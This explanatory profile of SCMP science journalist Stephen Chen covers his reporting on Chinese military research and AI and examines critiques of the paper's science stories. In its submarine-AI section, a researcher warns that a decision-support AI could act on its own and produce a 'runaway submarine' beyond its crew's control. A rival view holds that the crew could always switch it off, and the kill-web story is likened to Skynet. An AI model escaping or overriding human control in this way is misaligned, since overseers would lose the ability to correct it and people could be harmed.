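# Stephen Chen, science journalist at the South China Morning Post

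## Who is Stephen Chen, and how did he become a science reporter?

Stephen Chen is a journalist at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language daily newspaper in Hong Kong. He has worked there since 2006 and writes about scientific research in China, much of it with military uses. In April 2026, his author page on the paper's website listed him as science news editor. His stories reach readers abroad because he reports in English on work that Chinese institutes often publish only in Chinese, including studies by scientists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

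Little is publicly known about Chen himself, and most of it comes from his employer, in short author notes, a podcast listing and the bylines on his stories. Because Chen is such a common surname, the byline is the only safe way to tell that a story is his. In November 2025, for example, he shared the byline on an article about nuclear power with two colleagues, one of them named Frank Chen.

### The newspaper

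Tse Tsan-tai and Alfred Cunningham founded the SCMP in November 1903, when Hong Kong was a British colony, and it has long been the city's newspaper of record. Alibaba Group, the mainland Chinese e-commerce company, bought the paper from a listed Hong Kong publisher and still owns it. The SCMP therefore covers Chinese technology while belonging to one of the country's largest technology companies.

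The South China Morning Post claims a large audience outside Hong Kong. Its 2024 press release, *SCMP Appoints Anthony Wong as Head of People*, put its global reach at 35 million readers. Reach is a much looser measure than subscriptions, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people read about science.

The SCMP appeals to readers who don't know Chinese because its reporters can work from Chinese documents, and in some cases from Beijing, and then publish in English. The web addresses of Chen's stories place the science section within the paper's China news. The paper's description of the section lists research and breakthroughs by Chinese scientists first and developments elsewhere last, and links the subject to China's ambition to become a leading world power by 2035. A science reporter at the SCMP is therefore also a China reporter, which helps explain why so many of Chen's stories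 treat a laboratory result as a matter of national strength.

Chow Chung-yan has directed China coverage for nearly all of Chen's time at the paper. He started there as an intern in 1998, took charge of China coverage in 2007 and is now editor-in-chief, according to the South China Morning Post.

### From 2006 to science news editor

The only known details of Chen's education come from an older SCMP author note, which survives in a news aggregator's copy. It lists Shantou University, in the southern province of Guangdong, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It also mentions that he joined Semester at Sea, a study programme taught aboard a ship, on a scholarship from the Seawise Foundation. The note gives no dates, so it is unclear whether all of this came before he became a journalist. The SCMP's current author note omits these details.

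The current note gives 2006 as the year he joined but does not mention his first job at the paper. His beat in the early years is the largest gap in the public account of his career. The SCMP's feed of his articles carries only recent work, so it does not show whether the paper hired him to cover science or he moved to it from general news.

Chen was certainly reporting on science by the summer of 2018. In *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour*, Chen (2018) described software that Chinese researchers were building to advise diplomats. The SCMP ran the article in its science section on 30 July, with a byline that placed him in Beijing. A blog about China and the Middle East had reposted it by the next day.

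The article also gives a fair idea of the kind of science reporter he had become. Its main claim was that the foreign ministry already used an early system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. The most striking detail, that the system had vetted "nearly all foreign investment projects" in recent years, came from one unnamed researcher at the academy who spoke to him. In its statement to the South China Morning Post, the ministry confirmed only a general plan to use artificial intelligence in diplomacy and spoke of exploring new technology to improve its work.

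Chen quoted three named Chinese academics, including Liu Yu, who had helped to develop a war-gaming system for the PLA, and he asked the US State Department for comment. He also reported that the system could not yet make a strategic decision by itself, and that other government bodies were withholding data the ministry wanted. The story was more about state power than computing, and he interviewed people from foreign-policy institutes as well as laboratories.

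His move into an editor's job is harder to date. The earliest firm evidence is the South China Morning Post's listing for an *Inside China* podcast episode of 3 April 2024, which gives his title as "science editor". He had therefore become an editor by then, possibly years earlier. In the episode, he and the science reporter Holly Chik discuss recent Chinese research and the training of young scientists. The SCMP has not explained whether "science editor" is the same post as "science news editor", his title in 2026.

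Chen kept reporting after he became an editor. The feed of his articles lists eleven from September 2025 and eleven from November, nearly all under his byline alone, which is a heavy load for someone who also helps run a desk. Many of these articles start from a newly published paper. He often tells readers that the paper is peer-reviewed, meaning that other specialists checked it before a journal published it, though the check is much stricter at some journals than at others.

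His output then fell. The same feed lists two articles in December, three in January and two in the first week of February 2026. The next appeared on 5 April, when he reported a Chinese scientist's denial that the country's giant underwater drones were aimed at the US West Coast. The slowdown could reflect more editing, leave or a longer project, but there is no evidence showing which. His job title was also last confirmed in April 2026, so it is unclear whether he still held the post at the end of the year.

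### Why science?

The SCMP says in its current note on Chen that he investigates major research projects and has produced many exclusive stories, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". The newspaper wrote the note to promote its own journalist, and it doesn't explain how he came to do this work or what his motives are.

The World Federation of Science Journalists has an undated profile on its website, originally part of its "Science Journalist of the Week" series on Twitter, of a reporter in China it calls Stephen Cheng, who may be Chen. Cheng recalls that when he started in Beijing 15 years earlier, nobody paid attention to Chinese science because the popular topics were poverty, corruption and pollution. He says he saw "fire" in the eyes of humble scientists who wanted to change the world, kept digging, and found "a trove of explosive stories".

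Cheng is probably Chen, but this is an inference. The dates are compatible, since 15 years after 2006 is 2021, when Twitter still had that name. Chen worked in Beijing, at least in 2018. Cheng gives artificial intelligence that catches corrupt officials as an example of a story that can liven up a party, and Chen discussed the same subject on the SCMP's podcast in 2024. None of these points is distinctive enough to identify one reporter among the many who have worked in Beijing. The surnames also differ, and "Cheng" appears in the index of the WFSJ's *Meet the Members* collection as well as in the profile, so the spelling is not a slip on a single page. The profile names no newspaper.

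If the two are the same man, he came to science because it was a neglected subject with good stories in it. He doesn't mention a degree or an earlier scientific career. He also liked the mood of the work. Science is hard "but it gives hope", he writes, and a science reporter can keep smiling in a newsroom where everyone else is beating the drums of war. The remark is curious because so much of Chen's later reporting is about missiles, radar and submarines.

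The neglect had ended by 2025, when Chen was sharing bylines with several colleagues who covered Chinese science and technology. He and one of them, Ling Xin, reported the death of the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Chen-ning Yang that October.

Cheng advises newcomers to try as many disciplines as interest them and to work closely with their editors, who "are paid big to help". He also tells them to respect their readers, by which he means writing as if for primary school pupils. Chen's own articles fit the advice about variety and simplicity fairly well. His November 2025 article about hiding military jets from radar opens with Cleopatra in her bath, scrubbing herself with a loofah, the fibrous gourd at the centre of the research.

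## What does he cover, and how is a typical story made?

Chen writes mainly about weapons and other military technology. They were the subject of 31 of the 50 stories in the SCMP's feed of his articles in April 2026, which ran from 27 July 2025 to 5 April 2026.

| Main subject | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and defence | 31 | A small hypersonic missile that a naval gun can fire |
| Physics and engineering | 7 | A reactor in the Gobi Desert that runs on thorium |
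| Earth science | 4 | A gold belt in the Kunlun Mountains |
| Space | 3 | Chinese rivals to the Starlink satellite network |
| AI for civilian use | 2 | Software that guides the digging of a rail tunnel |
| Other | 3 | The death of the physicist Chen-ning Yang |

Five of the stories are mainly about AI, including three defence stories about military AI. The share of stories about defence did not drop when his output fell. Six of the eight stories since December 2025 are about defence.

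Some of these stories could be classified differently, because Chen often covers dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. In August 2025 he described a launcher that fires projectiles at space debris, and the headline raised the possibility that it could also serve as a weapon. A month later he wrote about a vast antenna, built to signal submarines, that geologists now use to look for ore. The table lists the launcher under space and the antenna under earth science. At least six of the 19 stories outside the defence row mention a military use or comparison in the headline or opening lines, so about three-quarters of his recent work touches on military matters.

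No story after 5 April 2026 is known to be his. The SCMP has kept publishing similar ones, including an April article about battlefield AI in a command tent, but it listed that one on its science page without a byline.

### From journal paper to news story

Most of these articles start from a paper in a Chinese-language journal. Often the only practical way to read such a paper is through the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that holds most of the country's journal literature. A reader abroad needs a subscription, good Chinese and some idea of which papers are worth opening. Much of Chen's work is therefore finding and reading papers before he writes. He found a paper on an anti-submarine system in *Electronics Optics & Control* and an account of national AI policy in *E-Government*, both journals with few readers outside China.

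He then names the team and its institution. The anti-submarine paper, for example, came from a team led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The affiliation helps readers judge whether the work comes from the armed forces, a state arms developer or a university, which may not be clear from the technology alone.

The most striking figures come next, usually near the top, and need careful reading. In February 2026 Chen reported that a new power source for microwave weapons, four metres long and weighing five tonnes, could deliver 20 gigawatts for up to a minute. Delivering 20 gigawatts continuously for a minute would take 1.2 trillion joules, roughly the energy of 290 tonnes of TNT, which no machine of that size could supply. The figure must be the peak power of very short pulses repeated over the minute.

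A comparison with American or Nato equipment usually follows. Nine of the 50 headlines name the United States, one of its agencies or Elon Musk's Starlink. When Chen wrote about a planned thorium-powered cargo ship, he noted that its reactor would match the thermal output of the one in the US Navy's Seawolf-class submarines. Such comparisons give lay readers a sense of scale. They can also flatter the Chinese side, since they may set a newly announced design against equipment that has been in service for years.

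The headline then describes what the research could mean. Many headlines include "could" or "may", but not all do. One from September 2025 reads "China fields Golden Dome prototype before the US can come up with a plan", referring to the missile shield proposed in Washington. Chen reported in the article's second paragraph that the Chinese system was still in the early stages of development. Newspaper editors often write the headlines, and it isn't known who wrote these.

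Other SCMP science stories have the same ingredients, though not always in the same order. One from May 2026, reprinted without a byline in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (*'New form of war'*, 2026), starts with a paper published on 29 April in *Command Control and Simulation*. The story names the lead engineer, Li Fukai, and his institutes, then covers American losses over Iran and the question of how US electronic warfare would fare against China's. The figures come later. For example, AI-designed radio signals cut the error rate under heavy jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

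Such a story gives readers the gist of a paper in English and enough names to trace the original. Specialists also use Chen's stories. *Chinese Sub Commanders May Get AI Help for Decision-Making* (2018), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, starts from one of his articles, published eight days earlier. News sites also retell his stories and credit the SCMP, but these retellings are not independent confirmation.

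### The rifle-carrying drone

A story from 25 January 2026 shows how much, and how little, the figures in such a report can establish. Chen (2026), in *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate*, described a military drone armed with a standard infantry assault rifle. It hovered 10 metres up and fired 20 single shots at a board 50 centimetres square, 100 metres away. All 20 hit, and half landed within an 11-centimetre radius. (The article converts the 10 metres to 3.2 feet; the right figure is about 33.)

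The study appeared in the *Journal of Gun Launch and Control*, according to one retelling, RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests* (2026). *China successfully tests rifle-wielding UAV* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, names the developers as the company Wuhan Guide Infrared and the PLA's Army Special Operations Academy.

Twenty hits in 20 shots is a good result, but the drone may still miss sometimes. If the shots are independent and each hits with probability *p*, the chance of 20 hits in a row is *p*²⁰. This drops below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.86, so the trial supports a true hit rate of at least about 86%, at 95% confidence. A drone that hits 90% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 in about one trial in eight.

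The shots may not have been fully independent either. If they all came from one rifle, with one sight setting, in the same weather, they are a less reliable guide to hitting the next drone on another day than 20 separate trials would be.

The spread of the bullets gives a second estimate of the hit rate. If they scattered evenly around the centre of the board in a bell-shaped pattern, with half of them within 11 centimetres of it, the expected hit rate at 100 metres would be 98% or 99%. At 200 metres, the same aiming error would spread the bullets twice as widely and only about two in three would hit the board, so the headline figure depends heavily on distance.

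The drone hit the target 19 times out of 20 at a shorter range of about 50 metres, according to GlobalSpec's *Armed drone achieves perfect accuracy in Chinese military tests*, and the developers blamed the miss on a manufacturing defect in the ammunition. They may be right, but soldiers get defective rounds too, so a hit rate meant to predict performance in the field should probably include the miss. The drone could also fire only single shots.

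The target in the controlled trial was a board, which can't run, take cover or shoot back. The reported figures don't show how the drone would perform in strong wind or under jamming, or whether it could tell a soldier from a civilian.

### His stories on artificial intelligence

Chen has covered military AI since at least 4 February 2018, the date CNAS gives for his article *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*. The article described a decision-support system for officers commanding the Chinese navy's nuclear submarines. The system would interpret sonar signals, flag threats and suggest manoeuvres that the captain had not considered. Chen's main source was an unnamed senior scientist on the programme, whose institution the article does not identify.

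The scientist told the South China Morning Post that fitting the software into a submarine's small, rugged computers was "like putting an elephant into a shoebox", and that the military cared more about a system that would not fail in battle than about fancy features. The navy had no plan to cut crews and wanted a human at every critical post.

Chen also found two named researchers who disagreed about the danger. Zhu Min, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Acoustics, warned that a system with its own way of thinking could produce "a runaway submarine" carrying nuclear weapons. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw no such risk in the foreseeable future, because the crew could always switch the system off and take manual control. Deng's answer assumes the central point in dispute, that people could still recognise a bad decision and override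 it in time.

The July 2018 story on foreign policy was about software called the geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A researcher at the academy told Chen that the foreign ministry's department of external security affairs ran it. She said it used deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, to forecast political upheaval and terrorist attacks with "encouraging results", but she gave no accuracy figures. Researchers also told him that such systems needed clear goals, which diplomacy often lacks at the outset, and that an operator could skew the results by changing the settings.

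Others may omit those qualifications when they take up a story. Scientific American's commentary *Algorithmic Foreign Policy* treated the system as a sign that foreign policy was slowly moving from diplomats to algorithms, although Chen's sources had insisted that people would make the final decisions.

In November 2018, Chen reported in *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'* that the Beijing Institute of Technology, a leading weapons research centre, had picked 27 boys and four girls, all aged 18 or under, from more than 5,000 applicants for a four-year course on intelligent weapons. These numbers came from the institute's website, which makes them better supported than most of the claims in his early AI stories. An unnamed professor involved in the selection said the students needed a passion for developing weapons and had to be patriots.

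A specialist in international science policy called the course "extremely powerful and troubling". The story also quoted China's foreign ministry, which told the SCMP it was "very aware" of the possible problems with autonomous weapons, according to Computing's *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons*.

In his 2019 article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Chen reported on an AI system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. The system compared records from more than 150 government databases, looking for signs such as an unexplained jump in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. When the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, it alerted the authorities.

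The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, in a trial limited to 30 counties and cities, or about 1% of the country's administrative area. According to the South China Morning Post article, more than 1.4 million party members and government employees were disciplined nationwide over the same period, and 8,721 is about 0.6% of that. The comparison is rough because the trial areas were poor and remote and may have had well under 1% of the country's officials. Still, the total alone does not show that the software caught more people than ordinary inspectors would have.

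The researchers acknowledged that Zero Trust was poor at explaining how it reached a conclusion. Zhang Yi, a party discipline official in Hunan province, said his office used the results only as a reference and that humans always made the final decision. Several local governments had already shut the system down, and no law gave a computer the right to search sensitive databases.

Chen relied heavily on interviews for these early stories, often with people who would not be named. In his later stories he works mostly from published papers. Outsiders can check these more easily, but they present the developers' own account of their work.

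In his 2023 article *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, Chen reported on AlphaWar, a war-gaming program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Its developers wrote in the journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* that it had "passed the Turing test" because experienced military strategists who played with or against it failed to recognise it as a machine. This test is much narrower than Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, which requires a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. AlphaWar trailed the best human strategists in coordinating units and using weapons.

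In June 2024, Chen described an "AI commander" in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. A team under Jia Chenxing had developed the software at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It imitated the experience, personality and even the flaws of human commanders, and it held supreme command in simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA. It had no such authority outside the laboratory, because China reserves command of its forces for the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Jia's team wrote that military AI held both potential and risk. The article gives the journal's name as *Common Control & Simulation*, evidently a mistake for *Command Control & Simulation*, which also published the paper behind the South China Morning Post's disputed story about the Chinese technology company Baidu.

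Chen wrote three more stories on military AI in September 2025. He first reported a flight test of an AI-assisted radar that tracked its target almost perfectly under jamming, while a conventional radar lost contact for about a quarter of the time. He cautioned that the developers had disclosed little data and had not identified the aircraft. Eight days later he covered the anti-submarine system from Meng Hao's group, under a headline claiming that it could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, suggested that the study might best be understood as psychological warfare. Chen's last AI story that month was about a "kill web", a network that links the PLA's sensors and weapons and is designed to keep working after heavy damage.

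His two civilian AI stories that autumn were gentler. In October he explained the government's "AI+" plan, which officials and experts had presented as a ten-year national blueprint, with robot companions by 2035. In November he wrote about software that helps engineers build a high-speed rail tunnel through mountains in Hubei province.

### His own views on AI

Chen is not known to have stated his own view on the risks of AI. None of the 50 stories in his feed comes from an opinion section. When danger comes up in his AI stories, he usually leaves the judgement to researchers, as he did with Zhu and Deng.

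Chen sometimes comments in his own voice. In the submarine article he remarked that Zhu's warning sounded like the plot of a science-fiction film. He opened the kill-web story with Skynet, the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and wrote that China "appears to be building a real-world analogue". He was comparing the two networks' ability to survive the loss of any one part. The headline went further, with a question about whether the PLA's network could "evolve to a Skynet", but a question in a headline is poor evidence of what a reporter believes.

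## How well has the reporting held up?

Critics have disputed at least eleven SCMP science stories published between January 2024 and May 2025, and the newspaper corrected two of them. None of the eleven is confirmed as Chen's. The reprints and critiques that quote them leave out the byline, and the feed of his articles starts only in July 2025, so the stories are evidence about the newspaper's science coverage, not about Chen. His title as an editor doesn't show that he edited any of them, and the first came out before the earliest firm record of him in that role.

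### The Baidu story

On 12 January 2024, the SCMP reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its AI to Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark, two commercial large language models similar to ChatGPT. The newspaper wrote in the article's second paragraph that the laboratory had created a "physical link" between the systems, which implied that the companies had cooperated with the army.

Baidu's US shares fell 7% that day. According to Xu (2024), in *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*, its Hong Kong shares closed 11.5% down at HK$100.50 on Monday 15 January. That fall, the largest since 2022, cut the company's value by about HK$36 billion (US$4.6 billion). Part of it was probably a delayed response to the drop in the US shares. Investors feared that the United States might impose sanctions on Baidu as it had on Huawei, according to AP's *Tech firm Baidu denies report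 that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked*.

The story's only source for the link was a December 2023 paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University. Zichen Wang translated the paper's key passages in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, published in his China newsletter, Pekingnology. The paper's experiments consisted of three prompts and three answers.

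In the first prompt, the researchers gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and some targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's command centre, and asked how the US would organise its attack. In the second, they asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie suggested, among other things, massing air-defence missiles around cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi. In the third, they gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked it to predict the next moves of the US-led forces.

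The rest of the paper set out a design for a battlefield "situation awareness agent", which Sun's team called a preliminary idea. Wang concluded that the laboratory had no military AI to connect. The passages he translated support this conclusion, since the researchers proposed a framework and did not report a working system.

The amended South China Morning Post story still describes a military AI that writes its own prompts without human involvement. Wang traced this claim to a Chinese term meaning "fully automatic", which Sun's team had used for the general idea of machines forecasting battles. The story also dates the Libyan scenario to 2011, but the real case was the American attack of 1986. The prompt supports the earlier date because it lists F-111F bombers, which the US Air Force retired in the 1990s.

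According to the story, the models "successfully predicted" the next American move. Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia objected that Ernie could have learned about the 1986 attack from its training data, so it might have recalled a right answer instead of predicting it. Sun's team also found Ernie's forecasts too general.

Baidu told the newspaper on Saturday that it had no partnership with the university and no knowledge of the project. It said that if the researchers had used its model, they had used the public version. On Monday evening, according to the Chinese technology news site TechNode, Baidu added that it provided no customised services to the military.

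The SCMP then withdrew its claim of a "physical link". It amended the text to say that the laboratory tested its system on Baidu's model, and added a correction note saying that no dedicated line connects the two. In his 2024 analysis, Wang timed the note at 6:04 pm on Monday, after the market closed. But in a 2025 review he placed it on Tuesday afternoon, after his own critique, and gave dates for both days that were off by one. Monday is more likely, because AP reported the amended wording that day. If so, his critique did not prompt the correction, since he published it early on Tuesday.

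The correction did not change the important fact that researchers at a PLA university had tried using two Chinese commercial models to predict battles. Baidu did not dispute this. But the headline still says that the military AI "connects" to commercial models, which is hard to reconcile with the correction. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, reported that a link to the paper worked in mainland China but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, which made the source harder for readers there to check.

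Two later reports support the broader point that the Chinese military is interested in such models, though neither supports a link between Baidu and the army. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that researchers, some of them at institutions under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

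### Wang's review of nine more stories

In *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, published by Pekingnology in 2025, Wang criticized nine more SCMP science stories, which had appeared between April 2024 and March 2025. He argued that each relied on a single Chinese paper, usually without comment from an outside specialist, and that the stories presented early designs as finished equipment. He also objected to the military framing, which he said presented the work of a few researchers as an act of the Chinese state and encouraged foreign readers to see Chinese science as a threat.

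Wang posted the Chinese papers so readers could check his account. Seven of the nine cases appear below. The other two, on a cable cutter and a quantum computer, follow separately.

| Date | What the SCMP reported | What Wang found in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2024 | An AI-controlled water cannon could change the game in the South China Sea | A system for steadying the jet, apparently tested on land beside a small river |
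| 16 April 2024 | Researchers put a cheap Nvidia chip into a hypersonic aircraft | A simplified engine model running on the chip, with more work needed before use in a vehicle |
| 18 April 2024 | A new method makes the F-22 fighter 60,000 times more visible to radar | A computer simulation of how to share out radar resources, with no mention of the F-22 |
| 23 August 2024 | Huawei's code beat a Nato protocol in an underwater test | A Huawei method as one of many components |
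| 13 September 2024 | Starlink signals can expose stealth aircraft | Detection of a small commercial drone as it crossed a set line |
| 11 October 2024 | A giant whirlpool may have caught the submarine USS Connecticut | An ocean survey that ended 11 days before the accident |
| 4 March 2025 | Ancient silk weaving solves the problem of cracks in stealth coatings | Laboratory tests of a knitted material |

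Wang could not find the figure of 60,000 in the radar paper. It appears to come from dividing two radar signatures given in the story, the 6 square metres the fighter would seem to have and the 1 square centimetre it is believed to have now. The second number is an estimate by outsiders, since the fighter's true signature is secret, so the headline figure was not an experimental result.

The Starlink story has a similar weakness. In the researchers' simulation, the system could detect a drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres only within a horizontal distance of about 77 metres. That range may be useful for guarding a building against small drones, but it is far too short for detecting a stealth fighter before it attacks.

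The SCMP rewrote the headline and opening of the underwater story to remove the reference to Huawei, and noted that the code was a widely used technology. The whirlpool story acknowledged that any connection with the submarine accident was uncertain. Wang objected more strongly to its claim that China had "declassified" the survey, because the scientists had discussed it publicly for years.

Wang did not name any reporter and asked others not to either. He blamed a "systemic erosion of editorial standards" in this type of story and asked the newspaper to review its work without firing anyone. He also praised the SCMP's "wealth of credible reporting" and called it the most essential global source of news on China. He did not name his employer in the review. He described himself as "just a guy with a newsletter" and said nobody had paid or prompted him to write it.

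Wang's review has some of the faults he criticises. He quotes no outside specialists and no reply from the newspaper, and he admits that he may have misunderstood the radar paper. He also asks how Chinese scientists could have flown F-22s past their radars, although the passages he quotes from the story don't claim that they did.

### The cable cutter

The most widely repeated of the nine stories appeared on 22 March 2025 under the headline "China unveils a powerful deep-sea cable cutter that could reset the world order". It described a tool that could cut armoured cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres. Its source was a paper in the journal *Mechanical Engineer* by a team from the China Ship Scientific Research Centre.

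The team had tested the cutter in a water tank, where it cut through armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. *China's Deep-Sea Cable Cutter*, published by India's World, also described the tests as ground trials. The pressure at 4,000 metres is about 400 atmospheres, while a tank adds only about a tenth of an atmosphere per metre of water. The test showed that the grinding wheel could cut the cable, but not that the motor and seals would work in the deep sea.

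The story's figures for the tool itself are consistent with each other. A wheel turning at 1,600 revolutions per minute with a torque of six newton-metres needs about one kilowatt, the stated power of the motor. A household angle grinder has roughly the same power.

The description of the target was less accurate. The SCMP wrote that the tool could sever the world's "most fortified" underwater lines. Cables at such depths are usually unarmoured and only 17 to 21 millimetres thick, according to the Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, which cited the cable industry's protection committee. Thin cables are easier to cut, though, so the threat could be real even if the story misdescribed the cables.

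The Lowy analysis also treated the "very public unveiling" of the cutter as a possible signal from Beijing. Wang replied that there had been none. The paper had come out on 24 February in a minor journal, available through a subscription database, and drew wide attention only when the SCMP wrote about it almost a month later. As Bloomberg passed the story on, as in gCaptain's *China Discloses Powerful Deep-Sea Cable Cutter, SCMP Reports*, the SCMP's decision to cover the paper started to look like a decision by the Chinese government to reveal the cutter.

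The SCMP called the study peer-reviewed. The journal charges authors and promises a decision within five working days, which leaves little time for a careful check, though reviewers may still have done one.

Wang made mistakes here too. He gave the cutter's total weight as 5.14 kilograms, but the Chinese text he quotes gives that as its weight in water, where buoyancy makes it lighter. He also mocked its 450-millilitre "fuel tank", but the cutter is electric, and the 450 millilitres are the oil inside it, which helps it withstand outside pressure. He dated the story both 22 and 25 March. His main point, that the test took place in a tank, still stands.

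### The quantum attack on encryption

Wang considered a story of 12 October 2024 one of the "lesser offenders". The SCMP reported that a team at Shanghai University had used a quantum computer made by the Canadian company D-Wave to attack three ciphers, Present, Gift-64 and Rectangle. These ciphers share a general structure with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which banks and armed forces use. The alarm in the story came from the researchers themselves, who wrote of a "real and substantial threat".

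These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds. The team used the quantum computer to search for patterns, called integral distinguishers, that separate a cipher's output from random data. The team found them for up to nine rounds, but the full ciphers use between 25 and 31. A distinguisher can help an attacker, but it does not reveal the key. The researchers reported that their method had only matched traditional mathematics. Wang criticised the SCMP for leaving this out and for waiting until the seventh paragraph to mention that the passcode was not yet available.

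Other outlets added to the confusion. The headline Wang quotes mentions only "encryption", while OODA Loop's *Chinese scientists hack military grade encryption on quantum computer* makes a stronger claim. Tom's Hardware included a second attack, whose methods do not appear in the abstract of the paper Wang posted. Some of the confusion came from an earlier paper, published in May, which Kowatek's *The sad, bizarre tale of hype fanning fears modern cryptography was slain* (2024) distinguishes from the correct one.

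In *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems* (2024), the American security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that China had cracked military-grade encryption. He thought the news article behind the scare "wasn't bad" but others had taken it "wildly out of proportion". He didn't name the article, so it may not have been the SCMP's.

### The space station robots

The South China Morning Post's *China plans to arm Tiangong space station with self-defence bots* (May 2025) was based on a talk rather than a paper. It reported that China was developing a system to push suspicious spacecraft away from its space station. Its source, Sun Zhibin of the National Space Science Centre in Beijing, said that a small robotic thruster could latch onto an intruder and move it to a safer distance.

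Sun had been giving a 90-minute popular-science talk at a university in Nanjing. According to China in Space's *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?*, he touched only briefly on future developments and did not set out actual plans for the station. A Chinese space newspaper had posted the whole talk online, so anyone who understood Chinese could check the context.

The SCMP's quotations show how the story came about. Sun listed "releasing a small robot to grab and redirect the object" among the ways "we" choose to respond, which sounds like more than speculation. But it doesn't establish that there is an approved programme, and "arm" is a strong word for a device that pushes things. The Indian broadcaster WION went further and accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit doesn't cover a robotic thruster.

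### The case for the newspaper

Neither Wang nor China in Space quotes a reply from the SCMP or Chen. The newspaper's clearest response was to correct the Baidu and Huawei stories. It deserves credit for publicising papers that few people outside China would otherwise have found. Wang traced the originals, but he complained that the SCMP does not link to them and that most readers will never search a Chinese database.

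Despite the complaint about single sources, the newspaper also sought further comment for some stories. The Baidu story quoted an unnamed computer scientist in Beijing. Reporters asked Nvidia for comment on the hypersonic story. For the encryption story, they approached the lead researcher, who declined to give details because the subject was sensitive.

Chen's confirmed stories are a fairer guide to his work, and some are careful about how far the research has progressed. In August 2025 he reported that a new jamming technique was still at an early stage and that its developers had checked its feasibility by computer. Later that month he wrote that the USS Connecticut had hit an uncharted underwater mountain, and his opening account did not mention a whirlpool.

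Other confirmed stories have the problem that Wang described, at least in their headlines, which Chen may not have written. In a December 2025 headline, the South China Morning Post announced that a refuelling test "extends China's drone swarm delivery range to US homeland". The article opened with a test in which one unidentified drone refuelled another.

### Reading many papers

Two investigations in 2026 also relied on Chinese research papers but used far more of them. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* drew on more than 80 papers and patents. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases.

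The subject was distillation, which means training a small AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one paper, a PLA unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. It then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the new model could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters also asked the White House, the Chinese foreign ministry, the PLA and OpenAI for comment, but none replied. It printed a response from Anthropic, whose model appeared in another paper.

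Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that in November Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. He found that Chinese military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Two of these researchers wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

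Reading many papers guards against treating one weak or eccentric study as Chinese policy, and it suits the questions behind these two investigations. A hundred papers are good evidence of what military researchers fear, but not of whether the fears are justified. The 80 papers about distillation don't show how common it is in the PLA, because the investigators were looking for examples of it.

Such reviews take far longer than a daily news story, and a reporter can do good work with one paper. Pomfret and Pang built their 2024 story around a June 2024 paper about the military chatbot. They identified which version of Llama the researchers had used, attributed the performance claims to the paper and reported Meta's statement that the PLA had no permission to use the model.
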